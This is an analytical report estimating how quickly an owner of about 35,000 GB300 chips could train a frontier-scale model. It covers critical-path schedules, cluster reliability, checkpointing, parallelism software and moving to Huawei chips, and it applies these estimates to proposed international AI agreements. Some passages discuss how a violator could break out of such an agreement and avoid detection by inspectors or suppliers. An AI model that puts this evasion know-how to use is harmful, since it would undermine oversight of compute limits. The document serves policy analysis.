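|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
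| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

There is no comparable breakdown for OpenAI's later spending. Its research compute budget was on course to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but that figure doesn't separate final runs from experiments.

If the final run is a fifth of the total, close to MiniMax's share, the 35,000 chips would need five times 189 days, or 945 days (about two years and seven months), for all of development. At OpenAI's share, they would need more than five years. The shares measure spending, and the cost of renting a chip depends on the hours, not on how hard the chip works. Applying the shares to cluster time is therefore reasonable, but they would overstate the number of operations in experiments, which leave chips idle more often.

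A newcomer could probably manage with less. OpenAI's $5 billion paid for research on later models as well as the ones it released, and a follower can skip many ideas the leaders already tried and dropped. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected followers to devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Leaving MiniMax's video models out of the final runs lowers its share to about 12%, though that figure is too low because the total still includes spending on video research. Three companies aren't enough to show how much experimentation a follower can avoid. A newcomer may also waste compute on mistakes that an experienced team wouldn't make.

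The calculation also omits reinforcement learning. In this stage the model spends much of its time generating answers for software to score, which makes poor use of the chips' arithmetic units, so Denain and Wu assume much lower utilisation than for pretraining. If reinforcement learning took a fifth as many operations as pretraining but ran at 7% utilisation instead of 35%, it would occupy the cluster for just as long. An inspector who counted only operations would greatly underestimate the time it takes.

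More chips shorten the final run, but they help less with work that has to happen in sequence. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that a US national project could gather the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. They warn that researchers would still have to scale up their runs in steps and test each one, which takes time however many chips they have. They suggest this may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected.

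### The critical path

Two hypothetical owners each have 35,000 GB300s installed and want to train a model with as much compute as Grok 4 used. The unprepared owner has no training staff. The prepared owner has a team that has trained smaller models, a finished data set and a tested recipe, and uses the cluster for other work until it decides to go ahead. Each timeline runs from the decision to go ahead until people can use the model. The final run takes six months, rounded from the 189 days calculated above. The other durations are illustrative.

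| Task | Can start when | Unprepared owner | Prepared owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Immediately | 6 months (months 0–6) | Already done |
| Commissioning the cluster for training | Immediately, with contractors | 4 months (0–4) | 1 month (0–1) |
| Preparing the data | Half of the staff have arrived | 8 months (3–11) | Already done |
| Experiments | The staff and the cluster are ready | 6 months (6–12) | 1 month (1–2) |
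| Final pretraining run | The data and the experiments are finished | 6 months (12–18) | 6 months (2–8) |
| Post-training | The final run is finished | 3 months (18–21) | 2 months (8–10) |
| **Sum of all tasks** | | **33 months** | **10 months** |
| **Time to a usable model** | | **21 months** | **10 months** |

The unprepared owner needs 21 months, although the tasks add up to 33. The critical path consists of hiring, experiments, the final run and post-training. Commissioning and data preparation happen alongside those tasks, so they don't extend the total. The other inputs therefore add 15 months to the compute time, not the 27 that adding up the delays would give.

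Speeding up a task shortens the project only while that task is on the critical path. If the contractors commissioned the cluster in two months instead of four, the unprepared owner would still need 21 months, because it would have nobody to run the experiments. If it hired its staff in two months instead of six, it would save only two months, because the team would then have to wait for the cluster. Similarly, if the data took 11 months instead of eight, the project would finish only two months late, because the data had one month to spare.

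This also makes such schedules optimistic. The final run can't begin until the data and the experiments are both ready, so a serious delay in either will hold it up, even if the other is ready early. A project with many parallel tasks will therefore usually take longer than a schedule based on their average durations. The table also leaves out failure. If the unprepared owner found a fault three months into the final run, spent two months on new experiments and started again, it would need 26 months.

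This estimate allows six months for experiments, assuming the owner can copy most of its training recipe from published work. If it had to experiment so much that the final run was only a fifth of the total compute, as the spending figures suggest, experiments would take about 24 months on the same cluster and the whole project would take 39 months. How much a newcomer can copy could therefore affect the project's length more than any other factor in the table.

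The prepared owner needs only four months more than the compute time, so a calculation based on chips alone estimates its breakout time fairly well, but it is a bad estimate for the unprepared owner. Doubling the number of chips would shorten the final run by three months for both, which is almost a third of the prepared owner's total time and a seventh of the unprepared owner's.

Preparation matters even more when the target is a fixed level that the leaders passed long ago. A training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would take days, so the prepared owner would need about four months in total and the unprepared owner about 15 months. Data preparation and experiments would probably also take less time for a smaller model, but the unprepared owner would still have to find staff.

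### Proposals that depend on breakout time

Several proposals for AI agreements state or imply a breakout time. They measure it from different starting points and mostly assume that the violator is ready to begin.

A proposal from September 2026 would copy the design of the 2015 agreement with Iran. Governments would limit AI so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from the permitted models to a dangerous one. A dangerous model would be one that could do AI research entirely by itself or help someone attack people with biological weapons. The target is longer than the one year used for Iran because AI progress is harder to predict, and an estimated three years might turn out to be only one year. Regulators could lengthen the time by allowing fewer chips or destroying the weights of the strongest models, and they would tighten the limits if somebody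 leaked a better training method.

The team in this proposal resembles the prepared owner, but it also starts with the best permitted model, which can help it write code and run experiments. Assuming such a capable team is sensible for a safety limit, because an agreement has to work against the most capable violator. But the proposal gives no method for calculating the two to three years, and the chip limits it would require could be severe. Suppose a run the size of Grok 4's were enough to produce a dangerous model. To lengthen the prepared owner's ten months to 24, regulators would have to make the final run last 20 months instead of six, which means cutting the 35,000 chips to about 10,500. Lengthening the total to three years would mean cutting the chips to about 6,600. Any improvement in methods would shorten the time again.

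In Gan's model of a pause, a follower whose own research runs at a steady speed catches up with a stopped leader after a time *T*:

*T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)*

Here *G* is the gap in capability when the leader stops, *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by picking up the leader's ideas, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. Copying is fastest at first, when there is most to copy. As the gap closes, the follower has to rely more on its own research, so closing a six-month lead can take a year.

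In the full model, research also speeds up as the stock of chips grows. Gan assumes that quadrupling the compute doubles the speed of research, so a stock of chips that doubles every six months doubles the speed every year. This is why the catch-up time shrinks during a pause. The catch-up time also depends on how similar the two sides are. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

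Gan includes a delay for the leader, which needs time to restart its programme after discovering the violation. A two-month delay brings forward the date at which the agreement stops being worthwhile from month 18.9 to month 10.9. But the follower, whose staff, data, software and methods are all included in *a*, resumes work at full speed on the day it decides to cheat.

That assumption makes a large difference. In Gan's example, the agreement remains worthwhile as long as the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up. A follower that cheats after two years needs only 5.74 months. If it first had to spend three months reassembling its team and testing its cluster, it would need about eight months, judging by how fast the catch-up time falls in Gan's results, and the agreement would still be worthwhile at that date. But Gan's countries continue their safety research during the pause,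 which would keep many of the same people and machines working. A start-up delay of close to zero is therefore realistic for an established programme, but much too short for a country that has never trained a large model.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the reasoning behind its limits on the size of a training run. The limits are set in FLOP because an inspector can calculate a run's total before it begins, while a model's capabilities can't be measured until it exists. MIRI's researchers admit they don't know how much compute a dangerous system would need, so they set the ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, well below today's frontier. A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP applies to the post-training of existing models.

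The FLOP limit gives no warning time by itself, because the 35,000 GB300s would pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about nine hours. The warning comes from another rule in the agreement, which forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach the limit. That figure implies a skilled operator who can keep each chip at about half of its peak 8-bit speed for two years. At 15% utilisation, the run would take more than six years. However, MIRI doubts that inspectors could reliably find clusters as small as 16 chips.

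The limits also depend on methods staying roughly the same. Inspectors would allow monitored runs to use only algorithms that existed before the agreement, and governments would ban research into better ones. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the agreement, think the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Governments could interview these people and protect whistleblowers. However, the agreement doesn't assume that a violator would lack skilled people.

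Scher and colleagues concede that leaving existing chips in use might make the breakout time too short. They suggest that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. Both owners in the example above start with working chips, and even the unprepared one has a usable model in under two years.

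## Turning chips into a cluster that stays running

The unprepared owner in the last example spent four months commissioning its cluster, so that thousands of chips could work as one machine and recover quickly when a part failed.

### Power, cooling and the network

A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GB300 chips on 18 trays, plus nine trays of switches to connect them, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). The power shelves in the older GB200 rack can supply 132 kilowatts, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*. That is about what 100 American homes use on average. Air can't easily carry that much heat out of one cabinet, so the racks need liquid cooling. Housing 35,000 chips would take about 486 racks, drawing up to 64 megawatts before cooling and other overheads. Firebird's first site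 has 2.4 kilowatts per chip, which would come to about 85 megawatts for 35,000 chips.

The power supply also has to cope with sudden changes in demand. The chips pause together when they save their work or wait for data, so tens of thousands of them can cut or raise their power use at the same moment. Meta called this an ongoing challenge in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Reflection AI, a US company that trained its first open-weight model on 6,144 GB300s, lost its entire fleet to power faults several times, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

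A chip can send about 900 gigabytes of data a second to other chips in its rack, but only about 50 to chips in other racks. Delays also grow with distance. In Meta's network, a message to another building takes 30 times as long as one within the rack, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

These speeds matter because the chips have to exchange data at every step of training. Each group of chips processes its own share of the data and computes corrections to the model's weights. The groups then combine their corrections before any of them starts the next step. At Meta, a full step takes about 20 seconds. For a model with 500 billion parameters, a set of corrections at two bytes each is a terabyte. A training server with eight links of 50 gigabytes per second each could send that in 2.5 seconds. On an ordinary office network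 of 10 gigabits per second, the same server would need more than 13 minutes, and its chips would be idle for most of that time.

A large model doesn't fit in one server. The saved state of Reflection's model, Beam, takes up 7.7 terabytes, about five times the memory of a server with eight B200 chips, so the software has to divide the model among many chips that exchange data throughout each training step. If a state's 35,000 chips sat in ordinary servers at hundreds of universities and companies, they could run many small jobs but couldn't train the largest models efficiently. Separate sites can work together if enough dedicated fibre connects them. Meta has joined several buildings into one network, keeping each copy of the model inside one building, and Epoch AI thinks Google probably trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres.

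### Lead times

Epoch AI estimates how long developers wait for computing power at different scales of investment. The last column below shows which waits remain for an owner whose chips are already installed.

| Main constraint | Investment | Lead time | With chips already installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero | Not needed |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months | Already over |
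| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | Already over, if the site suits training |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | Only for expansion |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | Only for making more chips |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | Only for making more chips |

The 35,000 chips fall between the second and third rows. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the cost of a GB200 rack, with its share of networking and storage, at $3.9 million, so 486 racks would cost about $1.9 billion. An owner whose chips are still in crates, or spread across small sites, would still have to wait much of the time it takes to get a data centre, although xAI built one for 100,000 chips in 122 days.

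An owner who already rents out a working cluster has none of these waits, but may never have used the cluster as a single machine. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 B200 chips that the Korean software company helped run for a model developer. Tests on two to four servers went well, but when the team started a job on 60, loading the data took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes, because the servers were all sending the storage system small, scattered requests. Engineers from several companies had to compare their records to find the cause, and their fixes cut the time to under eight minutes. A cloud firm whose customers each rent a few servers could have the same fault without knowing it.

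### How often a large cluster stops

In ordinary training every chip has to be working, and if one fails the whole job stops. The time between interruptions therefore falls in proportion to the number of chips:

*mean time between interruptions = mean time between failures per chip ÷ number of chips*

Meta's Llama 3 report is the usual historical example. During 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 H100s, the job had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours. About 78% of them came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. For each chip, that is only one interruption every 5.8 years, including failures in its share of the cables, memory, power supplies and software, which would be very good for a desktop computer. At the same rate per chip, a job on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour.

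Other operators report quite different rates. One cluster in the table, from Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025), used a new type of AI chip.

| Cluster | Chips in the job | Time between interruptions | Same rate on 35,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 87 minutes |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Lablup | 480 | 56 hours | 46 minutes |
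| Reflection | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 50 minutes |
| Microsoft, first months | Over 1,440 | 2.7 hours (median) | 7 minutes |

The operators don't all count interruptions the same way, but that can't explain such a wide range of rates. Meta's later job had the lowest rate, after its engineers had spent years finding and removing bad machines. Microsoft's new chips had a rate about 20 times higher.

The proportional rule may also underestimate how often very large clusters fail. At the rate of Meta's 32,000-chip job, 100,000 chips would stop about every 50 minutes, yet Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes. There is only weak evidence that the network explains the difference. *MCCL* (2026) repeats an estimate that faulty links alone would stop a 100,000-chip job within half an hour, assuming that each link fails once in five years. Alibaba's links fail much less often, at 0.057%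 a month by the figures in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At that rate, faulty links would stop a 100,000-chip job about every 13 hours. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, switches and cables caused only 5% of interruptions, compared with 23% for the chips' own memory.

### Saving work and restarting

To avoid starting again from the beginning, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to resume. If it saves too often, it wastes time saving. If it saves too rarely, each failure destroys more work. Suppose a save takes *δ* minutes, the interval between saves is *T* and the mean time between interruptions is *M*. Saving costs a share *δ/T* of the time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, which costs *T/2M*. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the formula that John Young published in 1974:

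*T = √(2δM)*

The share of time lost is then √(2*δ/M*). The table shows this share at Llama 3's failure rate. Its last column also counts ten minutes lost to each restart.

| Chips | Time between interruptions | One-minute save | Ten-second save | Ten-minute restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 186 minutes | Save every 19 minutes, lose 10% | Save every 8 minutes, lose 4% | Lose a further 5% |
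| 35,000 | 87 minutes | Save every 13 minutes, lose 15% | Save every 5 minutes, lose 6% | Lose a further 12% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | Save every 8 minutes, lose 26% | Save every 3 minutes, lose 10% | Lose a further 33% |

The formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the losses grow. Missing the best interval adds little lost time. Lablup's saves took 18 seconds, so the best interval was 45 minutes. The team saved every 134 minutes and lost 2.2% of its time instead of 1.3%.

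Good software can save a training run's progress with almost no slowdown. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, copies each machine's state into the memory of other machines while training continues. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can save progress after every step while slowing the cluster by less than 1%. Most of the lost time then comes from restarting after failures. On 100,000 chips, Meta needed up to ten minutes to recover from failures that came every 18 minutes, so it could train for only 44% of the time.

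Meta's engineers dealt with this by letting most of the cluster keep training. The cluster holds several complete copies of the model, each spread over a group of thousands of chips. When a chip fails, only its group stops. Once repaired, the group fetches the current weights from another group and contributes a correction of zero for one round, after which all the copies match again. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised useful training time to 80%. Meta measured the stall on 98,000 chips, but tested the effect on the model's accuracy on only 256.

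A restarted job can take much longer than ten minutes to return to nearly full speed. Reflection's job took a median of 9.7 minutes to complete its first step after a failure, then another 50 to get back to 95% of full speed. A typical recovery took about an hour, and 19 times the job crashed again before it had recovered.

### Slow machines and silent errors

A slow chip is harder to find than a dead one because it holds up every other chip in the job without producing an error message. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 chips in which 59% of large jobs had slow machines, which delayed those jobs by 35% on average. Another study it cites attributed most such delays to software that divided the work unevenly, so replacing hardware wouldn't always help.

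Meta finds slow machines by measuring how long each chip spends exchanging data. Healthy chips are ready early and have to wait for the slow one, which makes their exchanges longer, so engineers look for the chip with the shortest exchange times. Jobs can also freeze. Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 freezes, and their tool identified the server responsible in 97.8% of them.

ByteDance sometimes removes a group of machines without identifying exactly which ones are faulty. Its software compares what the program is doing on every machine, finds the few that differ, and removes the whole group they belong to. This can take out six or seven healthy machines along with one or two bad ones, a small loss in a job of nearly 10,000 chips.

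Silent errors are worse, because a faulty chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error, the other chips combine it with their own results, and the damage spreads through the model. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by bad numbers to seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of such faults in ByteDance's clusters.

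When the standard tests don't find the faulty machine, ByteDance reruns part of the job on small groups of machines. With 24 machines, it might first try six groups of four and find that the error occurs in the group with machines 12 to 15. It then regroups the machines so that 13 is with 1, 7 and 19. If the error occurs in that group too, machine 13 must be the faulty one. ByteDance took 71 minutes on average to deal with corrupted values, compared with about a minute and a half for the most common type of chip error.

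A mistake in a newcomer's training recipe can also look like a hardware fault. Microsoft's team spent 14 days diagnosing one failed run and lost 15 days of training. The cause was poorly chosen starting values for part of the model.

### How quickly operators improve

ByteDance kept a job on 9,600 chips doing useful work for up to 97% of the time over three months, and Meta reached 95–97% on 32,000. Reflection managed 77% over 21.9 days, although that figure counts 1.7 days when it used the cluster for something else. After it installed a batch of fixes, the figure rose to 92% for the last fifth of the run. The run in the earlier example would take 189 days on a cluster that never stops, 195 days at 97% useful time, and 245 days at 77%. Poor reliability could add nearly two months, but an operator as capable as Reflection could have avoided most of that loss.

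Microsoft's experience is the best guide to the learning period. Its team began using a cluster of 2,144 new chips in April 2025. By July, the team had kept a job running on 2,048 of them for more than 79 hours without interruption. Average recovery time fell from 2.5 hours to under ten minutes, and the time to return a broken server to use fell from 116 hours to 12. This timeline fits the four months in the earlier example, though Microsoft's engineers were not beginners. That example left two months to spare, so commissioning could take six months without delaying the final model.

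How long others have used the same chips matters too. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on Nvidia's GB200 racks. The copper connections inside them were unreliable even after long testing, and the tools for finding faults were poor. About 15 months later, Reflection had trained its first open-weight model on the successor, the GB300. Nvidia's next rack, Vera Rubin, was still in early testing in July 2026 (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, 2026). A newcomer in a hurry might do better with last year's chips, because others have already found their faults.

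Spare machines help, but they reduce the number of chips available for the main job. Reflection assigns 64 of the 72 chips in each rack to a large job and uses the rest for less urgent work until something breaks. At that ratio, an owner of 35,000 chips would train on about 31,000, and the 189-day run would take 213 days even without interruptions. ByteDance keeps only four spare machines for a job on 1,024.

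### Buying the skill, and losing it

An owner can buy much of this. In the Korean project, SK Telecom ran the cloud service, Nvidia maintained the hardware, VAST Data handled the storage, Lablup managed the scheduling software, and Upstage developed the model. Reflection's cloud provider repaired most of the servers that failed from power faults. Microsoft has published the code for its system. A well-funded newcomer with willing suppliers needs few in-house experts in cooling or switches, but it needs people who can tell hardware faults from problems in the training recipe.

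Suppliers might withdraw once a breakout became known, because their governments could order them to stop sending parts, engineers and software updates. Even small dependencies can delay a run. After a hardware replacement in the Korean cluster, nobody renewed some of the chips' software licences, and the job could not restart for hours because it was short of servers. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported that 2–5% of its hardware fails each month and that many of the faults need vendor repair. If an owner lost that share of its servers every month and could repair none, the 189-day run would take 202–228 days.

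So withdrawing support after training had begun would probably delay a prepared owner by only two to six weeks, or less if it had stockpiled parts. Withdrawing it during commissioning would be much more disruptive, because that is when the owner depends most on people who have seen the faults before. ByteDance and Meta would be less exposed at either stage, because they wrote their own tools and employ the people who use them.

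Outside engineers who maintain a rented-out cluster also make a secret breakout harder, because they would probably notice if its usual customers disappeared and one job took over most of the chips for six months. The owner could send the engineers away first, but doing so would also be a warning sign.

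## Training software and how much of the chips' speed it delivers

A cluster can run for weeks without a fault and still do useful arithmetic at little more than a tenth of its peak speed. How close it gets to the peak depends largely on the training software.

### Dividing a model among thousands of chips

No single chip can hold a large model during training. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a guide to Nvidia's free training library, adds up the memory needed for a model with 405 billion parameters. The parameters take 810 gigabytes and the corrections to them take 1,620. The optimiser's records on the parameters take 4,860, and the intermediate results kept for working out the corrections take 5,575. The total would fill 161 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. The work is also divided among chips for speed, because one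 GB300 would need about 18,000 years for a run the size of Grok 4's.

Developers combine several ways of dividing it. One is data parallelism, described earlier, in which groups of chips process different text and then combine their corrections. The groups communicate rarely enough that they can be in different racks. But each group needs a full copy of the model, which is too big for one chip, so developers also have to divide each copy among the group's chips.

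Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. One chip might hold the left half of a matrix and another the right half. Each computes part of the answer, and then they exchange their parts. The chips do this in every layer, so developers usually keep chips that share matrices inside one server or rack, where the links are fastest. If developers cut the matrices too finely, each chip gets multiplications too small to keep it busy.

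Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers, like an assembly line. The first group of chips runs a small batch of text through the first few layers, passes the results to the next group and starts on another batch. Little data moves between groups, so this works across racks. The drawback is that the last group has nothing to do at the start of a step and the first group has to wait at the end:

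*idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (batches + stages − 1)*

With 16 stages and 64 batches, the chips are idle for 15/79 of the time, or 19%. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports the same figure for a 718-billion-parameter model that Huawei trained in 16 stages. Huawei cut the idle time to 10.5% by giving each group of chips two smaller slices of the model instead of one large one, so that work reaches the last group sooner. The stages also have to take equally long, because the others wait for the slowest. The final part of Huawei's model took 2.5 times as long as an ordinary layer, too long for a stage sized for two layers, so Huawei split it across two stages.

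Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the large open-weight models of the past two years. Many of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each of these layers and uses eight per token, so only 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters are active for any one token. Developers put different experts on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to its experts and back in every one of these layers. Yan and colleagues found that these exchanges can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time if they aren't optimised.

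Routers also tend to send more tokens to some experts, which overloads those experts' chips while others sit idle. Developers can penalise uneven routing, but in Huawei's tests a strong penalty made the model worse at predicting text. They can also drop the tokens that a busy expert has no room for, but Huawei's largest model would have lost about 8% of all tokens that way. Huawei instead moved busy experts to other chips during the run, which raised utilisation by a tenth.

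Nvidia's layout for training DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s combines these methods. The software divides the model into eight pipeline stages of 128 chips each. Within a stage, each pair of chips splits the matrices of the attention layers (which relate each token to the earlier ones), and the 64 pairs work on different text. The 128 chips also hold two full copies of the stage's experts, with four experts from each layer on every chip.

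The best layout depends on the hardware. Each set of experts occupies 64 chips. With H100s, those chips are spread across eight servers with slow links between them, so most of the tuning goes into exchanging data while the chips are computing. In a GB200 rack, all 64 chips have fast links, and the main delay comes from the CPUs that send the chips their instructions. A team that has tuned its software for one generation of Nvidia chips therefore has to redo part of that work for the next.

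### Calculating utilisation from a published run

DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024 and is far from today's frontier, but DeepSeek published everything needed for the calculation. It trained the model's 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.664 million hours of H800 time for pretraining:

*total FLOP = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>*

*chip time = 2.664 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds*

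*speed per chip = 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 9.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second*

The H800's 16-bit peak is 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>, so utilisation was about 35%.

The same run can yield quite different percentages, depending on which peak speed is used and which operations are counted. DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in an 8-bit format, and utilisation was only 17% of the chip's 8-bit peak. The factor of six leaves out some of the arithmetic in the attention layers. Nvidia's engineers count about 17% more operations per token for this model, which would put DeepSeek's utilisation at 41% of the 16-bit peak.

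Measuring speed in tokens per second avoids these problems when the model is the same. The table compares DeepSeek's run with the benchmarks Yan and colleagues published in 2026, using Nvidia's counting method throughout.

| DeepSeek-V3 trained by | Chips | Format | Tokens per second per chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2024 | 2,048 H800 | Mostly 8-bit | 1,543 | 41% |
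| Nvidia, 2026 | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 1,412 | 37% |
| Nvidia, 2026 | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 3,298 | 34% |
| Nvidia, 2026 | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 4,020 | 42% |
| Nvidia, 2026 | 256 GB300 | 8-bit | 4,730 | 49% |

DeepSeek's private 2024 software was about 9% faster per chip than Nvidia's free 2026 software, even though DeepSeek used H800s, which have slower links than the H100s Nvidia used. A team using the free software would therefore lose only a little speed. The real gap is probably somewhat wider, because Nvidia forced the router to spread tokens evenly in its benchmarks, which a real run can't do.

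The GB200 results also show that 8-bit training raised the speed by 22%, although the chip's specifications imply a doubling. The gain was smaller because much of the time goes into work other than multiplying matrices. A 22% gain would shorten the 189-day run in the earlier example to about 155 days, instead of the 94 days expected from a doubling.

### What is free and what laboratories write themselves

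A newcomer with Nvidia chips can download nearly all the software it needs for a first training run. PyTorch, the usual library for building neural networks, is free, and so is Megatron-Core, the Nvidia library used in the benchmarks above. DeepSeek has released several of its own components, including DeepEP, which sends tokens between experts and is now an option in Megatron-Core. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, said in July 2026 that it had contributed code for its new attention method to vLLM, a free program for running models.

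Nvidia also publishes the settings it used for DeepSeek-V3 and a procedure for finding good settings for other models. Engineers first find layouts that fit in memory, then choose the one with the least communication, and finally measure what is still slow. They can do the first step before the cluster exists, because Megatron-Core can simulate a large cluster on a single chip.

The free software works best for designs that other people have already trained. For its K3 model, which has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, Moonshot wrote its own method of keeping the load even. It also had to write new kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip. An early version of K3 did most of the work to speed them up. The largest developers have also written their own software for very large clusters, such as the recovery systems at Meta and ByteDance. Nvidia says others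 have used Megatron-Core on "clusters scaling up to thousands of GPUs", so an owner who wanted to use all 35,000 chips in one job would probably have to solve some problems itself.

Governments can't do much to withhold this software. They could stop Nvidia from supplying updates, but a newcomer could keep running its existing copies on its existing chips.

### Software for reinforcement learning

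Pretraining software handles text that already exists, usually in pieces of equal length. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write the text first. Once other software has scored a batch of its attempts, the training software adjusts the weights and sends them to the copy of the model that writes the next batch. The model writes one token at a time, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast the chips' memory is. Training processes many tokens at once, so its speed depends mainly on how fast the chips do arithmetic. Developers therefore use a separate program for each job and have to coordinate the two.

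Yan and colleagues give three reasons this is difficult. If both programs share the same chips, each has to clear its data from memory quickly when the other takes over. The training program has to export the full set of weights after every step. Attempts also vary greatly in length. The longest may run to 128,000 tokens or even a million, and the average is often a quarter to half as long. If every chip worked on one attempt and then waited for the slowest to finish, the chips would be busy only 25–50% of the time.

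The writing and training programs also round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. The learning method assumes that the probabilities match. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can send a token to another expert, which makes the mismatch larger and can destabilise training. One remedy is to record which experts the writing program used and make the training program use the same ones.

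China Telecom, a state-owned phone company that also trains models, runs the two programs at the same time on separate groups of chips. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how the company starts more tasks than it needs, so that a few slow ones don't hold up the rest. The company also lets an unfinished attempt continue after the weights change. A single attempt may therefore contain text from different versions of the model, so the software records which version wrote each part.

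Free frameworks such as veRL, Slime and NeMo RL can manage this process, with Megatron-Core doing the training. They don't supply the thousands of isolated computers an agent needs to practise on when it learns to write software, or the tasks and reliable ways of checking the results. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies with little compute will probably still have to build such systems, even if they train on a stronger model's outputs.

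### Changing from Nvidia to Huawei

A developer that switches to another maker's chips can keep its staff, data and most of its training recipe, but it has to replace much of its software. PyTorch and Megatron-Core normally rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools and ready-made kernels, which work only on Nvidia chips. Huawei's Ascend chips have an equivalent called CANN, and an adapter lets PyTorch use it, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026). That study, which looked at running finished models, found that the Ascend version of vLLM had only some of the Nvidia version's features. The gaps matter for training too, because reinforcement learning depends on programs like vLLM to generate text.

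In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek, encouraged by Chinese officials, had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips for training. The story relied on unnamed sources. It mentioned unstable chips and slow links as well as poor software, so it's unclear how much of the trouble came from software.

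By May 2025, Huawei's own engineers had trained Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilisation, up from about 19% at the start. But they had inside knowledge of the chips and could design the model to suit them. They simulated about 10,000 possible designs and chose the fastest. China Telecom also fitted its model's design to the chips, on a smaller scale, and found that 45 wide layers trained about 10% faster on Ascend chips than 60 narrower ones. A laboratory that wants to keep a design made for Nvidia chips has to change the software instead.

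*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, gives the best measurement of what that involves. The institute's engineers further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910C chips. With existing free software, utilisation was 11.67%. Communication took 52% of the time. The kernels for the model's unusual attention method took about a quarter of the rest, and spent most of it moving data instead of calculating. The engineers changed the layout and rewrote the slowest kernels, which raised utilisation to 34.22% and made the same work almost three times as fast.

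This was a smaller test than pretraining a frontier model. It started from an already trained model and used about 1,000 chips, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Huawei also helped. Even so, the final utilisation was close to what DeepSeek achieved on Nvidia chips in 2024, which suggests that the slow start was mainly a software problem.

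Larger runs have followed. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which also has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on Chinese chips (Shen, 2026, *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*). By November, China Telecom was using 8,192 Ascend 910C cards to pretrain a model with 285 billion parameters.

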